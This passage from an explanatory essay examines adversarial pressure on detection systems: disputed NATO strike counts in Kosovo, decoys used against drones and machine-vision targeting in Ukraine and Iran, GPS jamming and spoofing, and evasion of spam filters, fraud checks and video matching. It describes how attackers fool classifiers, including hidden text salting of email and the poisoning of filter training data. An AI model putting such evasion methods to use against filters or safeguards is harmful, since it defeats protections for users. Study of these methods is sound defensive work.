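Newsweek took its figures from a draft report by a NATO team that had searched the ground in Kosovo. The gap between 14 and 93 exists partly because the two figures count different things. A British defence minister explained in Hansard (2000), the record of the UK Parliament, that NATO's 93 included damaged as well as destroyed vehicles. The team had found 26 wrecks: 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air. Newsweek's figure includes only the tanks that were still there when the team searched.

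For the larger figure, analysts began with 1,955 mission reports in which aircrews reported hitting something. They accepted a strike only if at least one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite picture or a controller's statement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), by Stephen Aubin, says the work took 200 people nine weeks, and that 55 percent of the accepted strikes had one supporting source and 45 percent had two or more.

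NATO's defenders make a good case that the Yugoslav army removed the missing wrecks before the search team arrived. The team reached the freshest sites four weeks after the bombing and others only after three months. Armies routinely recover damaged vehicles, and the Yugoslav army had about ten days to withdraw and roughly a hundred heavy transporters. The 26 wrecks the team found were all beyond repair, which fits this explanation.

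John Barry, one of the two journalists behind the Newsweek story, answered in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000). He wrote that the team had visited virtually every site where a pilot claimed a kill and had found neither debris in the craters nor marks from dragging heavy vehicles. An army might tow away a damaged tank, he argued, but it would hardly clean out every crater. He also wrote that in just over four in ten of the strikes with a single supporting source, that source was a flash detected by a satellite's infrared sensor. The flash confirms that a bomb went off but usually reveals nothing about what it hit. On Barry's figures, such strikes would make up about 22 percent of the validated total, or more than 240.

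Aubin replied in the same issue that these single sources were strong enough to remove all doubt, but he did not discuss the flashes. He explained that NATO reached 93 by adding 77 validated strikes to the 26 wrecks and subtracting 10 it had counted twice. According to Barry, however, the analysts could make a case for only 77 and then reclassified 16 multiple hits as separate kills.

All the parties had something to defend. Aubin wrote in the magazine of the Air Force Association. Rebecca Grant, who wrote *True Blue*, had consulted for the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign. Barry was defending his own story, and the Serbian general who admitted to losing 13 tanks also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO planes. The 26 wrecks are a firm minimum for vehicles destroyed. NATO's figure of 93 may be right, but it depends on evidence that outsiders could not inspect, and nobody answered Barry's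 objection about the flashes.

### Twenty-five decoys in 1,102 strikes

In June 1999 a headline in The Times of London claimed that NATO had dropped thousands of bombs on dummy roads, bridges and soldiers. NATO's own assessment counted 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, which is 2.3 percent. (The four categories of vehicle that Air & Space Forces Magazine lists, including 339 other military vehicles, add up to only 974, and it does not explain the difference. With 974 as the total, the share would be 2.6 percent.)

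The 2.3 percent figure may understate the role of decoys, because nearly half of the mission reports never became validated strikes. If each validated strike matches one report, 853 reports are left over, and nobody knows how many of these were attacks on decoys. If, for illustration, a fifth of them were, that would add about 171 decoys, and the share among all reported hits would be 10 percent. Attacks on decoys may be more likely to go unconfirmed than attacks on real tanks, because a plywood tank carries no fuel or ammunition that might explode and leaves no steel hull for a reconnaissance aircraft to photograph.

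A decoy also entered the count only if somebody recognised it as one. A dummy that fooled the pilot and then the analyst who watched the cockpit video went into the records as a tank, so the better the decoys were, the fewer of them NATO would have counted. Satellite detection of the flash can't correct this error, because a bomb makes much the same flash over a dummy as over a real tank.

The 2.3 percent figure is the share of NATO's strikes that hit decoys. The Yugoslav army would have cared more about the share of its decoys that drew a strike, which neither NATO's assessment nor its critics reported. If NATO hit 25 decoys, that share would be half if the army had put out 50 and one in twenty if it had put out 500.

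Pilots also made mistakes that were not the result of adversarial pressure. Barry quotes the search team's view that aircrews had probably misidentified many civilian vehicles as tanks or personnel carriers. Those errors may have been the gravest of the campaign.

### Wooden howitzers in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have used decoys on a much larger scale. The BBC reports many thousands of full-size models and says that at least half of the apparent weapons of some types are fake. In August 2022 an unnamed Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that wooden copies of the HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. The Kyiv Independent's *Washington Post* (2022) relays the claim and adds that this early success led Ukraine to build more. In June 2023 a video that seemed to show a drone blowing up a Ukrainian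 tank spread on Russian social media. Ukraine then released footage of a soldier laughing beside the burning wreck and saying that the Russians had hit his wooden tank.

Metinvest's figures are the most specific. By August 2023 it had given the army more than 250 mock-ups of guns and radar stations, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine starts utilizing iron decoy equipment to deceive Russian strike drones* (2023). In early October the head of its workshop said that the Russians had struck about half of the 250. Three weeks earlier, a company spokesman had told CNN that the Russians had destroyed "many hundreds". Both statements can be right only if the company had delivered far more than 250. The lower figure is safer because it comes with a total. Later totals are scarce. Berliner Zeitung, a German newspaper, still cited the August 2023 figure of 250 in November 2026.

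Volunteers also make decoys. One group, Na Chasi, says it has made about 160 copies of the M777 towed howitzer. Ukraine's allies had sent a little over 150 real ones. Two people can assemble a copy in three minutes without tools.

Decoy makers learn from results much faster than the soldiers who paint stripes on trucks, because a burnt decoy has clearly drawn fire. Metinvest counts the decoys that the Russians destroy, and its designers change any design that survives too long. This trial and error creates persistent adversarial pressure, even though the decoys are made of foam, plywood and old sewer pipe.

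This adversarial pressure falls mostly on people. Russia often attacks the fake howitzers with the Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target. According to Militarnyi, the copies are good enough to deceive the Lancet's operators even at close range, though the claim appears in an account of the company's own work.

### The F-16 at Kanatovo

On 26 January 2026, a Russian BM-35 drone hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at Kanatovo airfield in central Ukraine, about 200 kilometres from the front. Some Russians celebrated until they saw in the drone's footage that the air intake had the wrong shape and the wings drooped. Večernji list (2026), a Croatian newspaper, reports that even Rubicon, the elite Russian drone unit that carried out the attack, admitted it had hit a fake.

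The newspaper describes the BM-35 as a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by watching its video. If so, a person probably made the mistake, and the case tells us little about AI. But it does show how such mistakes can become public. The drone filmed the strike, the Russians released the video, and the decoy was a poor copy. If its wings had been straight, the Russians might have counted the strike as a destroyed F-16.

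Ukraine also has some real F-16s that cannot fly. The United States supplied them as training aids, and Ukraine can park them as decoys. A model that labels one of these an F-16 is correct, so better image recognition would not reveal that the target is worthless, and an opponent would have to notice that the jet never takes off.

### Mannequins with machine guns

In November 2026, Russian troops set up fake firing positions along roads in occupied Ukraine, apparently to deceive drones that use machine vision. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) describes pickup trucks carrying mannequins in uniforms and helmets beside mock machine guns. The displays imitate the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones. According to UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars* (2026), the vehicles no longer run.

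The real mobile teams had not stopped Ukraine's attacks on supply trucks. Russian military bloggers say that Ukraine uses Hornet-2 drones, which can identify targets on their own. The mannequins would make sense as bait for such a drone. They might look lifeless to a person, but a detector trained to find people and pickup trucks would register the outlines of both.

The mannequins' purpose is nonetheless a guess. Focus' *Манекены в боевой экипировке у дорог*, a Ukrainian report, notes that the source of the pictures does not explain why the Russians put the mannequins there, and that the theory about AI came from analysts. Another possible purpose is to make the area look better defended than it is, since a human pilot who sees a machine-gun team may choose another road. Drone attacks on the mannequins would be a success if they are bait but a failure if they are meant to deter.

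UNN says there is no reliable data on whether the tactic works. Even a video of a drone hitting a mannequin wouldn't settle whether the model had failed. If a person approves each strike, as Brave1's spokesman says, both the software and its operator would have had to accept the target.

### Dummy launchers in Iran

The Kosovo dispute over tanks recurred in the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, this time over missile launchers. After five weeks the Pentagon claimed to have struck more than 11,000 targets, according to i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*. Iran had deployed many decoys, including dummy launchers, and US intelligence analysts could not say how many of the launchers they had seen hit were real. The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) takes this from a New York Times report of 3 April.

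Iran still had about 75 percent of its mobile launchers, according to later assessments that the Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* relays from the Washington Post. Iran also hid launchers underground and reopened damaged bunkers within hours, and the published figures don't separate the effect of these measures from that of the decoys.

The United States and Israel also used decoys meant to fool people. Before their first large strike, they placed inflatable aircraft at air bases to mislead Iranian analysts who studied satellite images, according to Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets*.

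Evidence about decoys can be fake. In March, ProPakistani's *Iran Reportedly Use Decoys of F-14 Fighter Jets to Trick US-Israel Airstrikes* (2026) repeated claims that Iran had painted the outlines of fighter jets on the ground, and reported a dispute over whether a helicopter in an Israeli strike video was real. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found that widely shared pictures of such painted aircraft carried the watermark of an AI image generator.

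### What a $600 howitzer buys

Decoys are common because they cost so little compared with the weapons they attract. In the simplest calculation, the expected gain from one decoy is

*G* = *p* · *W* − *D*

where *W* is the price of the weapon, *p* is the chance that the decoy draws it, and *D* is the price of the decoy. Pavlo Narozhny, whose volunteer group makes plywood M777s, told the BBC that each costs 500 to 600 dollars and that a Lancet costs about 35,000. For the chance, Metinvest's report that the Russians struck about half of its decoys gives *p* = 0.5. The expected loss to Russia is then 0.5 × 35,000 = 17,500 dollars, against 600 for the decoy, which leaves a gain of 16,900. The decoy would pay for itself even if only one in 58 drew a Lancet.

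The inputs are rough, and all of them come from people who make decoys. The prices are for one group's decoys, and the chance of a hit is for another's. Metinvest's figure of one half also includes hits by other weapons, and an artillery shell costs far less than a Lancet. Other errors have the opposite effect, because decoys that had survived until October 2023 could still draw fire later, and a decoy can draw fire more than once. Narozhny claims that one of his decoys, repaired with sticky tape and screws, has survived at least 14 Lancets, which would be worth 490,000 dollars in total. In NV's *How Ukraine misleads Russian troops with decoy weapons*, Metinvest's chief operating officer says the Russians fired a missile worth about 1.5 million dollars at a fake electronic-warfare station.

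The formula leaves out the crew who risk their lives to set up the decoy. It also leaves out the benefit that the real howitzer, which costs several million dollars, may survive because the drone went elsewhere. Another omitted benefit is information about the enemy's position. A Ukrainian platoon commander said his unit used strikes on decoys to work out where the Russian guns were.

Decoys have less of an advantage against cheaper weapons. Against a Hornet at the reported 6,000 dollars, the same decoy with the same chance of drawing a drone would cost the enemy 3,000 dollars on average, five times the decoy's price instead of 29 times. It would need to draw a drone one time in ten to break even. That may be one reason the Russians put mannequins on old vehicles instead of building replicas of new ones.

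### What a sound measurement would need

Counts of burnt decoys and validated strikes cover only the attacks that took place. A proper study would include everything the drone or aircraft passed over, including the decoys and real vehicles it did not attack. For each object, the researchers would record whether it was real, whether the model flagged it, whether a person approved the attack and whether a weapon hit it.

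They could then compare the attack rates for decoys and real vehicles. Suppose a drone unit attacks 30 percent of the decoys it flies over. If it also attacks 30 percent of the real howitzers, it can't tell them apart. If it attacks 80 percent of the real ones, it is telling many of them apart, although it still wastes drones on decoys. Records of the model's score before the operator saw the picture would show whether the model or the operator made the mistake.

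Only the records of the army that placed an object could show whether it was real. The attacker's video is not enough, because nobody on the attacking side recognises the most successful decoys.

A test range could supply much of this without a war. Researchers could park real and fake howitzers at random spots, film them by day and night, and give the same footage to a detector and to trained analysts. Adding thermal and radar images one at a time would show how much each sensor helps. Researchers would have to repeat the test, since Metinvest redesigns decoys that survive too long and drone makers can retrain their models.

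In wartime, each side has only half of the records needed to judge how well decoys worked. For Kosovo, someone would have to compare NATO's mission reports, including those NATO never validated, with the Yugoslav army's list of where it had placed its decoys.

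## Jammed and falsified navigation signals

Armies use radio transmitters to send drones, shells and bombs off course. The signals can disturb every satellite navigation receiver within range, and they also reach airliners and tankers, which navigate by the same satellites.

### How a receiver finds its position

Navigation satellites, such as those of the American Global Positioning System (GPS), broadcast the time and their own positions. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive, as Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* explains, and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, and an error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats the clock error as one more unknown and solves an equation for each satellite:

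|*x* − *s*| = *c* · (*t* − *b*)

Here *x* is the receiver's position, *s* the satellite's known position, *t* the measured travel time, *b* the clock error and *c* the speed of light. The three coordinates of *x* and the clock error *b* make four unknowns, so the receiver needs four satellites.

The signals are easy to drown out because the satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the signal from an equally powerful transmitter 20 kilometres away is a million times stronger.

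Jamming leaves the receiver with too few usable signals to give a reliable position. Pilots usually notice this at once, according to the *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. Spoofing supplies counterfeit signals whose times are consistent with each other, so the receiver calculates a wrong position with no sign of error in the arithmetic, and a cockpit alarm may never sound. To catch the error, the crew or the software has to compare the position with an independent source, such as radar, a landmark or an inertial unit, which senses acceleration and turns to track movement since the last known position.

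Crude spoofing is easy to notice. In the Strait of Hormuz, navigation screens have shown supertankers circling over dry land and container ships drifting through a nuclear power plant, according to Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. A false position a few hundred metres from the true one would be harder to spot and more dangerous near rocks.

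The two attacks often come together. Ramsey Faragher, director of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, explains in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* that jamming first makes a receiver lose the true satellites. When the receiver searches for them again, it may lock on to stronger false signals. Even a crew that notices something is wrong may not know why. Franklin (2026) notes in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, written for the EU's aviation safety agency, that pilots may at first suspect a fault in their own aircraft.

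### Hit rates in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS and an inertial unit. In 2014, before the war, DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, described it as accurate to within 10 metres. The wartime hit rates come from confidential Ukrainian military assessments, which The Washington Post obtained and reported in May 2024. The Japan Times (2024) carried a New York Times article about two such reports. Unnamed people had shown the New York Times one report and only described the other. Kyiv Post relays the New York Times' figures for Excalibur, which cover nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023.

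| Weapon | Reported result | Period | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shell | Over 50 percent hits, then under 10 percent | Early 2023 and the following months | Leaked assessment (Washington Post) |
| Excalibur shell | 55 percent hits, then 6 percent | January and August 2023 | Confidential report (New York Times) |
| JDAM, a kit that turns a plain bomb into a guided one | Over 60 percent hits for much of the year, with a low in July | 2023 | Leaked assessment (Washington Post) |
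| GBU-39, a small guided bomb | Nearly 90 percent hits | Between November 2023 and April 2024 | Leaked assessment (Washington Post) |
| Guided rockets from HIMARS launchers | Misses of 15 metres or more | Reported in May 2024 | Ukrainian officials, unnamed (Washington Post) |

The two rows for Excalibur probably rest on the same records, so they don't confirm each other. The assessment attributes the fall to jamming but warns that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that nobody observed where many of them landed. Some guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective even though they don't use GPS, and the Ukrainians could not say why. Something besides jamming may therefore have contributed to both declines.

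Unnamed sources disagree about HIMARS rockets. One senior Ukrainian official said they were "completely ineffective" by the second year of the invasion, but according to the same newspaper article, Kyiv still considers them effective. The leaked documents contain no assessment of them. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, was the only official who spoke on the record. He said that one adapted weapon had failed for several reasons, including jamming, but he did not name the weapon or give a hit rate. Experts thought he meant a ground-launched version of the GBU-39.

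A lost signal alone does not seem to explain the JDAM misses. *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cites public figures of 5 metres' accuracy with GPS and 30 metres with the inertial unit alone, so a bomb that only lost GPS should land within about 30 metres of its target. Yet some landed up to three-quarters of a mile (about 1.2 kilometres) away. Kyiv Post describes weapons using false time signals in their calculations, which could explain such errors. Another possibility is that the inertial unit started from a wrong position, because Russian jammers also disturb the navigation of Ukrainian aircraft.

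The attackers were also persistent. Ukraine began using JDAMs in February 2023, and their hit rate fell within weeks. The United States delivered improved guidance in May, but Russian forces increased their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July.

### Drones that steer by camera

A drone normally uses satellite signals to determine its position and a radio link to send video to its pilot and receive commands. The enemy can jam either. Ukraine turned to machine vision largely because drones were losing the link before they reached their targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). In the simplest version, the pilot chooses a target, the software stores an image of it, and the drone keeps steering towards it after the link fails. Russia began using this on the Lancet-3 in the second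 half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024. Russian developers say that a later drone, the Tyuvik, also navigates without satellites, using image recognition and a stored map.

Jamming can't stop the last part of such an attack, so the defender has to change what the camera sees, with the paint and decoys that both armies already use. This takes more work, because a jammer can protect everything beneath the cone of sky it covers, while paint protects only the truck it is on. It also shifts the adversarial pressure to the drone's trained model, which the defender may recover if a drone crashes.

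The early models failed even with little enemy interference. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. Nothing suggests that the debris was a decoy. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said that small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. The Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that neither side had used AI drones at scale. The AI-assisted Hornets used to hunt Russian trucks in 2026 suggest that this judgment is out of date.

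Besides machine vision, both armies responded to jamming by adopting drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's video and commands without radio. The pilot recognises the targets on these drones, so the enemy has to deceive a person rather than software.

### Airliners and tankers

Aircraft in an IATA data-sharing programme for airlines lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 times in 2023 and 56.1 times in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1, or about one loss every 17 or 18 flights. These numbers come from the aircraft's own recordings, so they don't depend on whether pilots file reports. But solar storms and faulty equipment can also interrupt the signal, so a recorded loss doesn't prove there was an attack.

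Pilots' and airlines' reports rose faster than recorded losses. IATA (2026) says that between 2023 and 2025, reported jamming increased by 67 percent and reported spoofing by 193 percent, while recorded losses rose by 43 percent. Pilots may have become more willing to report, or the two sources may be counting different things. The steepest increase, in spoofing, is based only on reports, because IATA is still developing a way to detect spoofing in flight recordings. For 2026, RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, cites reporting that more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors had encountered suspected spoofing by March.

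Spoofing can also disrupt safety equipment. IATA warns that the system that alerts pilots to rising ground may call "Pull up" for no reason, or give no warning when it should. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference.

Most figures for shipping come from companies that sell tracking data. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that one of them, Windward, counted more than 1,100 affected commercial ships in Gulf waters on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Windward counted more than 1,650 on 7 March. Lloyd's List Intelligence, another company, counted 655 between the start of the war and 3 March, so the two companies' methods clearly differ.

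Windward's worldwide totals are less reliable evidence of a trend. The company counted about 6,700 affected vessels in the last quarter of 2025 and 124,235 in the third quarter of 2026, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. The 18-fold rise in nine months probably reflects a change in what Windward counts as well as more jamming.

The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) quotes an expert who told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026. The year may be wrong, because Windward had published an average of 972 ships a day for 15 to 18 June of what appears to be 2025.

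Public maritime bodies report the problem but count incidents less closely. JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, reported significant jamming and spoofing across the Gulf and the approaches to Hormuz in mid-March. A station on the Danish island of Bornholm had registered 30 cases by August 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025, according to Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026), a Swedish report. One cargo captain said he lost a proper signal for a whole day between Gdańsk and Gotland, so his autopilot stopped and the crew had to steer by hand.

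### Groundings and a collision

IATA's summary of the 51 airline accidents in 2025 does not attribute any of them to interference. The most common types included tail strikes, landing-gear trouble and aircraft running off runways. This is only mildly reassuring, because governments had completed just 63 percent of the accident reports due for 2019 to 2023.

The evidence at sea is stronger but still unofficial. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after its displayed position jumped hundreds of miles south, and salvage took more than five weeks. Tracking firms attributed the grounding to spoofing, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, but the ship's operator did not confirm this. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports that the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn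 collided and caught fire in the Gulf of Oman on 17 June 2025, during GPS interference in the area. It adds that such a collision can happen without any false signal if two tired crews each turn to avoid the other.

Faragher is more definite, blaming interference for two groundings and one collision in 2025 that together cost about $100 million. None of these attributions comes from an official accident investigation.

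### Bystanders and targets

IATA names armed forces as the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, though they are usually aiming at something else. Faragher calls jamming an "easy, straightforward shield" against drones, and Hunt writes that commercial ships are not the target. Analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf are experiencing navigation* think the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, as well as Iran, may have been transmitting in the Gulf, which would make the two countries harder to hit with satellite-guided weapons.

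GPS disruption sometimes involves no adversary. On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, reported GPS outages, and one container ship's displayed speed briefly passed 100 knots. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) quotes official minutes that give a GPS test as the likely cause.

The California ships faced no adversarial pressure, even though their screens were wrong, because they had no opponent. A tanker near a wartime jammer is harder to classify, because somebody is deliberately attacking receivers of the same kind. But the attacker does not respond to what the tanker's crew does. Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures when Ukraine received better JDAM guidance, whereas an army running a jammer has no reason to defeat a tanker's radar if the captain learns to navigate by it. The number of victims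 also does not measure the number of attempts, since one transmitter can disturb hundreds of ships at once. Unaimed interference is better described as exposure to a conflict between others. It can still wreck a ship, and engineers have to design for it, but it is weak evidence that civilian systems have determined opponents.

Some interference at sea is aimed at civilian ships. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, says in its *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026) that attackers have broadcast false positions near a vessel's course, for ships that do not exist, to make the vessel turn or change speed. According to evidence given at the parliamentary hearing, Iran particularly targeted tankers and container ships. Those crews do face adversarial pressure, and some states also deliberately target civilian systems in other fields.

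Little of this pressure is on AI systems. A satellite receiver solves equations that engineers wrote, and the public descriptions of Excalibur and JDAM mention satellite positions and inertial sensing but no trained model. As these sources describe them, a ship's position broadcasts and an aircraft's ground-warning system don't use one either. Fibre-optic drones can also work without AI. The exceptions are drones that recognise targets or terrain by camera. The Ukrainian hit rates therefore show how hard an army will work to defeat a guided weapon, but not how often a model would fail under the same effort.

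False positions can still reach civilian AI indirectly. Ships broadcast their positions to one another, and a ship with a spoofed receiver broadcasts a false one, as the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) explains. Windward markets its tracking platform as AI and uses these broadcasts to map the interference. A model that used the same data to predict arrivals or flag smuggling would first need to recognise the false tracks, even if the jammer's operator did not know the model existed.

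## Spam, fraud, content moderation and malware

Spam filters, fraud checks, content moderation and malware scanners all have opponents who respond to what the defender does. When a mail provider improves its filter, for example, spammers have a strong reason to adapt because blocked messages earn them nothing. An army whose jammer happens to reach a tanker doesn't have the same reason to adapt to the tanker's defences.

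### One round of spam

Suppose a spammer wants to sell fake watches. They write 20 versions of an advertisement and send each to a few accounts they opened with large mail providers. Eighteen land in the junk folder. The spammer drops those, makes small changes to the other two and sends them to a million people, without needing to know why those two got through.

The provider learns of its mistake from users who press the "report spam" button. Each report is an example that the filter may have got wrong. Staff or software have to check the reports, because people also report newsletters they once signed up for, and a filter trained on those would block mail that others want. The provider then retrains the filter on the checked examples, which stops the two versions from getting through, and the spammer writes 20 more.

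9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (December 2024) described a language model that Google had trained on spam, malware and phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or card numbers). The model reviewed 1,000 times as much user-reported spam a day as before.

Attackers in the other three fields also learn by trial and error. A thief with a stolen card number sees immediately whether a payment goes through. Someone who posts a banned video can see whether it stays up, and a malware author can test the malware against an antivirus program on their own computer. The defender usually finds out later, sometimes weeks later if a cardholder doesn't read the monthly statement. Some attackers also try to poison a filter's training data.

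### Adversarial classification as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this contest as a game between two players. The filter labels each message as spam or legitimate. The spammer can alter spam before the filter sees it but can't touch anyone else's mail. In their experiments, the two players received these payoffs:

| Outcome | Filter | Spammer |
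|---|---|---|
| Spam blocked | +1 | 0 |
| Spam let through | −1 | +20 |
| Legitimate mail let through | +1 | 0 |
| Legitimate mail blocked | −10, −100 or −1,000 | 0 |

The spammer also pays for every change. In the simplest version of the game, they can only add words, at a cost of one point each. They turn a message *x* into a disguised message *x′* only if

*W*(*x*, *x′*) < 20

where *W* is the total cost of the changes. If a disguise would cost more than that, they send the message as it is.

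The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, then the standard type for spam. It gives each word a score, the logarithm of how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail. It blocks a message if the scores of its words add up to more than a threshold.

In an example with invented numbers, an advertisement full of words like "free" and "cash" scores 6 points above a spam filter's threshold. The recipients are linguists, so the spammer adds "syntax", "dialect" and "phonetics", each of which lowers the score by 2.5 points. The message is now 1.5 points below the threshold and gets through. Adding the words cost 3 and getting through earned 20, for a profit of 17. A cruder advertisement that starts 65 points above the threshold would need 26 such words, which would cost more than the 20 earned by getting through, so the spammer doesn't add them.

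Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a real linguistics list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the simulated spammer could add words, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

They then built a filter that accounts for this trick. For each message that looks innocent, the filter calculates which spam messages a spammer could have turned into it with the least effort, and adds their probabilities to the chance that the message is spam. It missed only 93 of the messages with added words and blocked no legitimate mail. It did less well against synonyms, missing 164 messages.

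The 93 is close to a best case for the defender. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer and the defender know each other's costs and payoffs, and that the spammer knows exactly how the ordinary filter works but doesn't know that the new one accounts for disguised spam. A real spammer knows less about the filter, which helps the defender, but can also do something the defender didn't predict.

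In a longer version of the game, the spammer and the filter took turns adapting. When the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was high, they never settled on fixed strategies. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next. The spammer then dropped those words, and they stopped being signs of spam. Todd Humphreys expects the same cycle with the paint on Russian trucks.

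Even when nobody disguised spam, raising the penalty for blocking a real message from 10 to 1,000 increased the ordinary filter's misses from 94 to 165, because the filter had to let more doubtful messages through to avoid blocking real ones. An attacker benefits from this caution, just as the crew of a painted truck benefits if drone makers avoid training a model that would also pick out school buses.

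Dalvi and colleagues saw no sharp line between civilian and military cases. They list spam and fraud together with counter-terrorism and with aerial surveillance, "where targets are camouflaged with increasing sophistication". In their account, the data in all these fields change because of the classifier. Shopping data also change, for example in winter, but shoppers aren't trying to defeat a model. This test separates the spammer from the jammer's operator better than the civilian-military distinction does, but it doesn't measure how strong the pressure is in each field.

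### Fourteen billion messages a day

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam messages a minute and stops more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. That is about 14 billion blocked messages a day. If Gmail misses one in a thousand, about 14 million more reach inboxes each day. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports that Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, so the average user would receive one piece of spam about every six months.

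There are two reasons to be cautious about the 99.9 percent figure. First, Google can count only the spam that it recognises or that users report, so its total leaves out messages that fool the filter and go unreported, much as NATO could not count the decoys that fooled its analysts. Second, Google says its new language model helped block 20 percent more spam than before, but a filter that already stopped 99.9 percent would have had almost nothing left to catch. Either the amount of spam grew, Google widened its definition of spam, or the earlier filter was less effective than Google claimed.

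Google also said in its post that users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. 9to5Google presented this as a fall in the scams that reached inboxes, but user reports would also fall if scams became harder to notice.

There are far fewer separate attempts to deceive the filter than there are messages, since one campaign may send the same text to millions of people. Google's *Every product, safer in all kinds of ways* reports more than 120 million blocked phishing attempts a day, less than 1 percent of the blocked messages if the undated figures come from the same period.

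Spammers still add words to get past filters, as Dalvi and colleagues modelled in 2004, but they can now hide those words from the recipient. An email can contain formatting instructions, like those in a web page, that make text invisible to the recipient while the filter still reads it. *Too salty to handle*, from Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, calls this "hidden text salting" and finds it widespread in malicious email. In the 2004 game, the spammer lost a point for each added word. A spammer who hides the words can add thousands without spoiling the sales pitch, so the limit of 20 no longer applies.

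TechRadar's *Hidden text "salting" is letting hackers craft devious email attacks* describes a case in which attackers got an email past Microsoft's spam filter by hiding French words in it. Others impersonated the bank Wells Fargo using characters that take up no width on the screen. A filter can check for signs of hidden text, such as formatting that makes text invisible. But Cisco Talos also finds hidden content in legitimate email, so a filter that blocked all of it would block some legitimate messages.

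### Payment fraud

Banks have a better idea than mail providers of the attacks they miss, because customers who lose money usually complain. UK Finance, which represents British banks, put losses to payment fraud at £1.17 billion in 2024. Banks stopped a further £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal uses a card or account without the owner's permission. That was 67 pence of every pound that criminals tried to steal this way.

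The banks' 67 percent is a share of money and the 99.9 percent Google claims against spam is a share of messages, so the gap doesn't show that fraudsters are better at evasion than spammers. In the banks' figure, one large theft can outweigh thousands of small ones that were blocked. Banks may also accept some fraud because they lose business when they refuse honest customers.

*Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper that builds on the 2004 game, gives a hypothetical example in which fraudsters notice that a huge payment is likely to set off an alarm and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. Suppose a bank's model stops 60 percent of fraudulent payments of 2,000 dollars but only 2 percent of those of 100 dollars. A thief can expect 800 dollars from trying one large payment, and about 1,630 from trying up to 20 small ones if the first alarm ends the use of the card. This assumes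 that the model scores each payment separately. A model that scores the whole series might flag 20 purchases in an afternoon, and the thief would then have to spread them out and risk that the owner cancels the card.

Criminals have also adapted by deceiving customers instead of the fraud-detection model. Banks now confirm many online card payments with a single-use code sent to the customer's phone, and a payment with the right code looks more genuine. UK Finance reported that criminals were tricking customers into handing over these codes, and that cases of fraud in online and telephone card purchases rose by 22 percent in 2024 to nearly 2.6 million.

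### Copies of the Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these during upload, so up to 300,000 got through before being removed.

Facebook had the original and could match identical copies automatically, but it found more than 800 visibly different versions. Facebook said that some people worked together to edit and re-upload the video in ways designed to defeat detection, while others filmed a television or computer screen with their phones. Both kinds of copy were hard to match, but only the deliberate evasion was adversarial pressure. Facebook did not publish how many copies each group uploaded.

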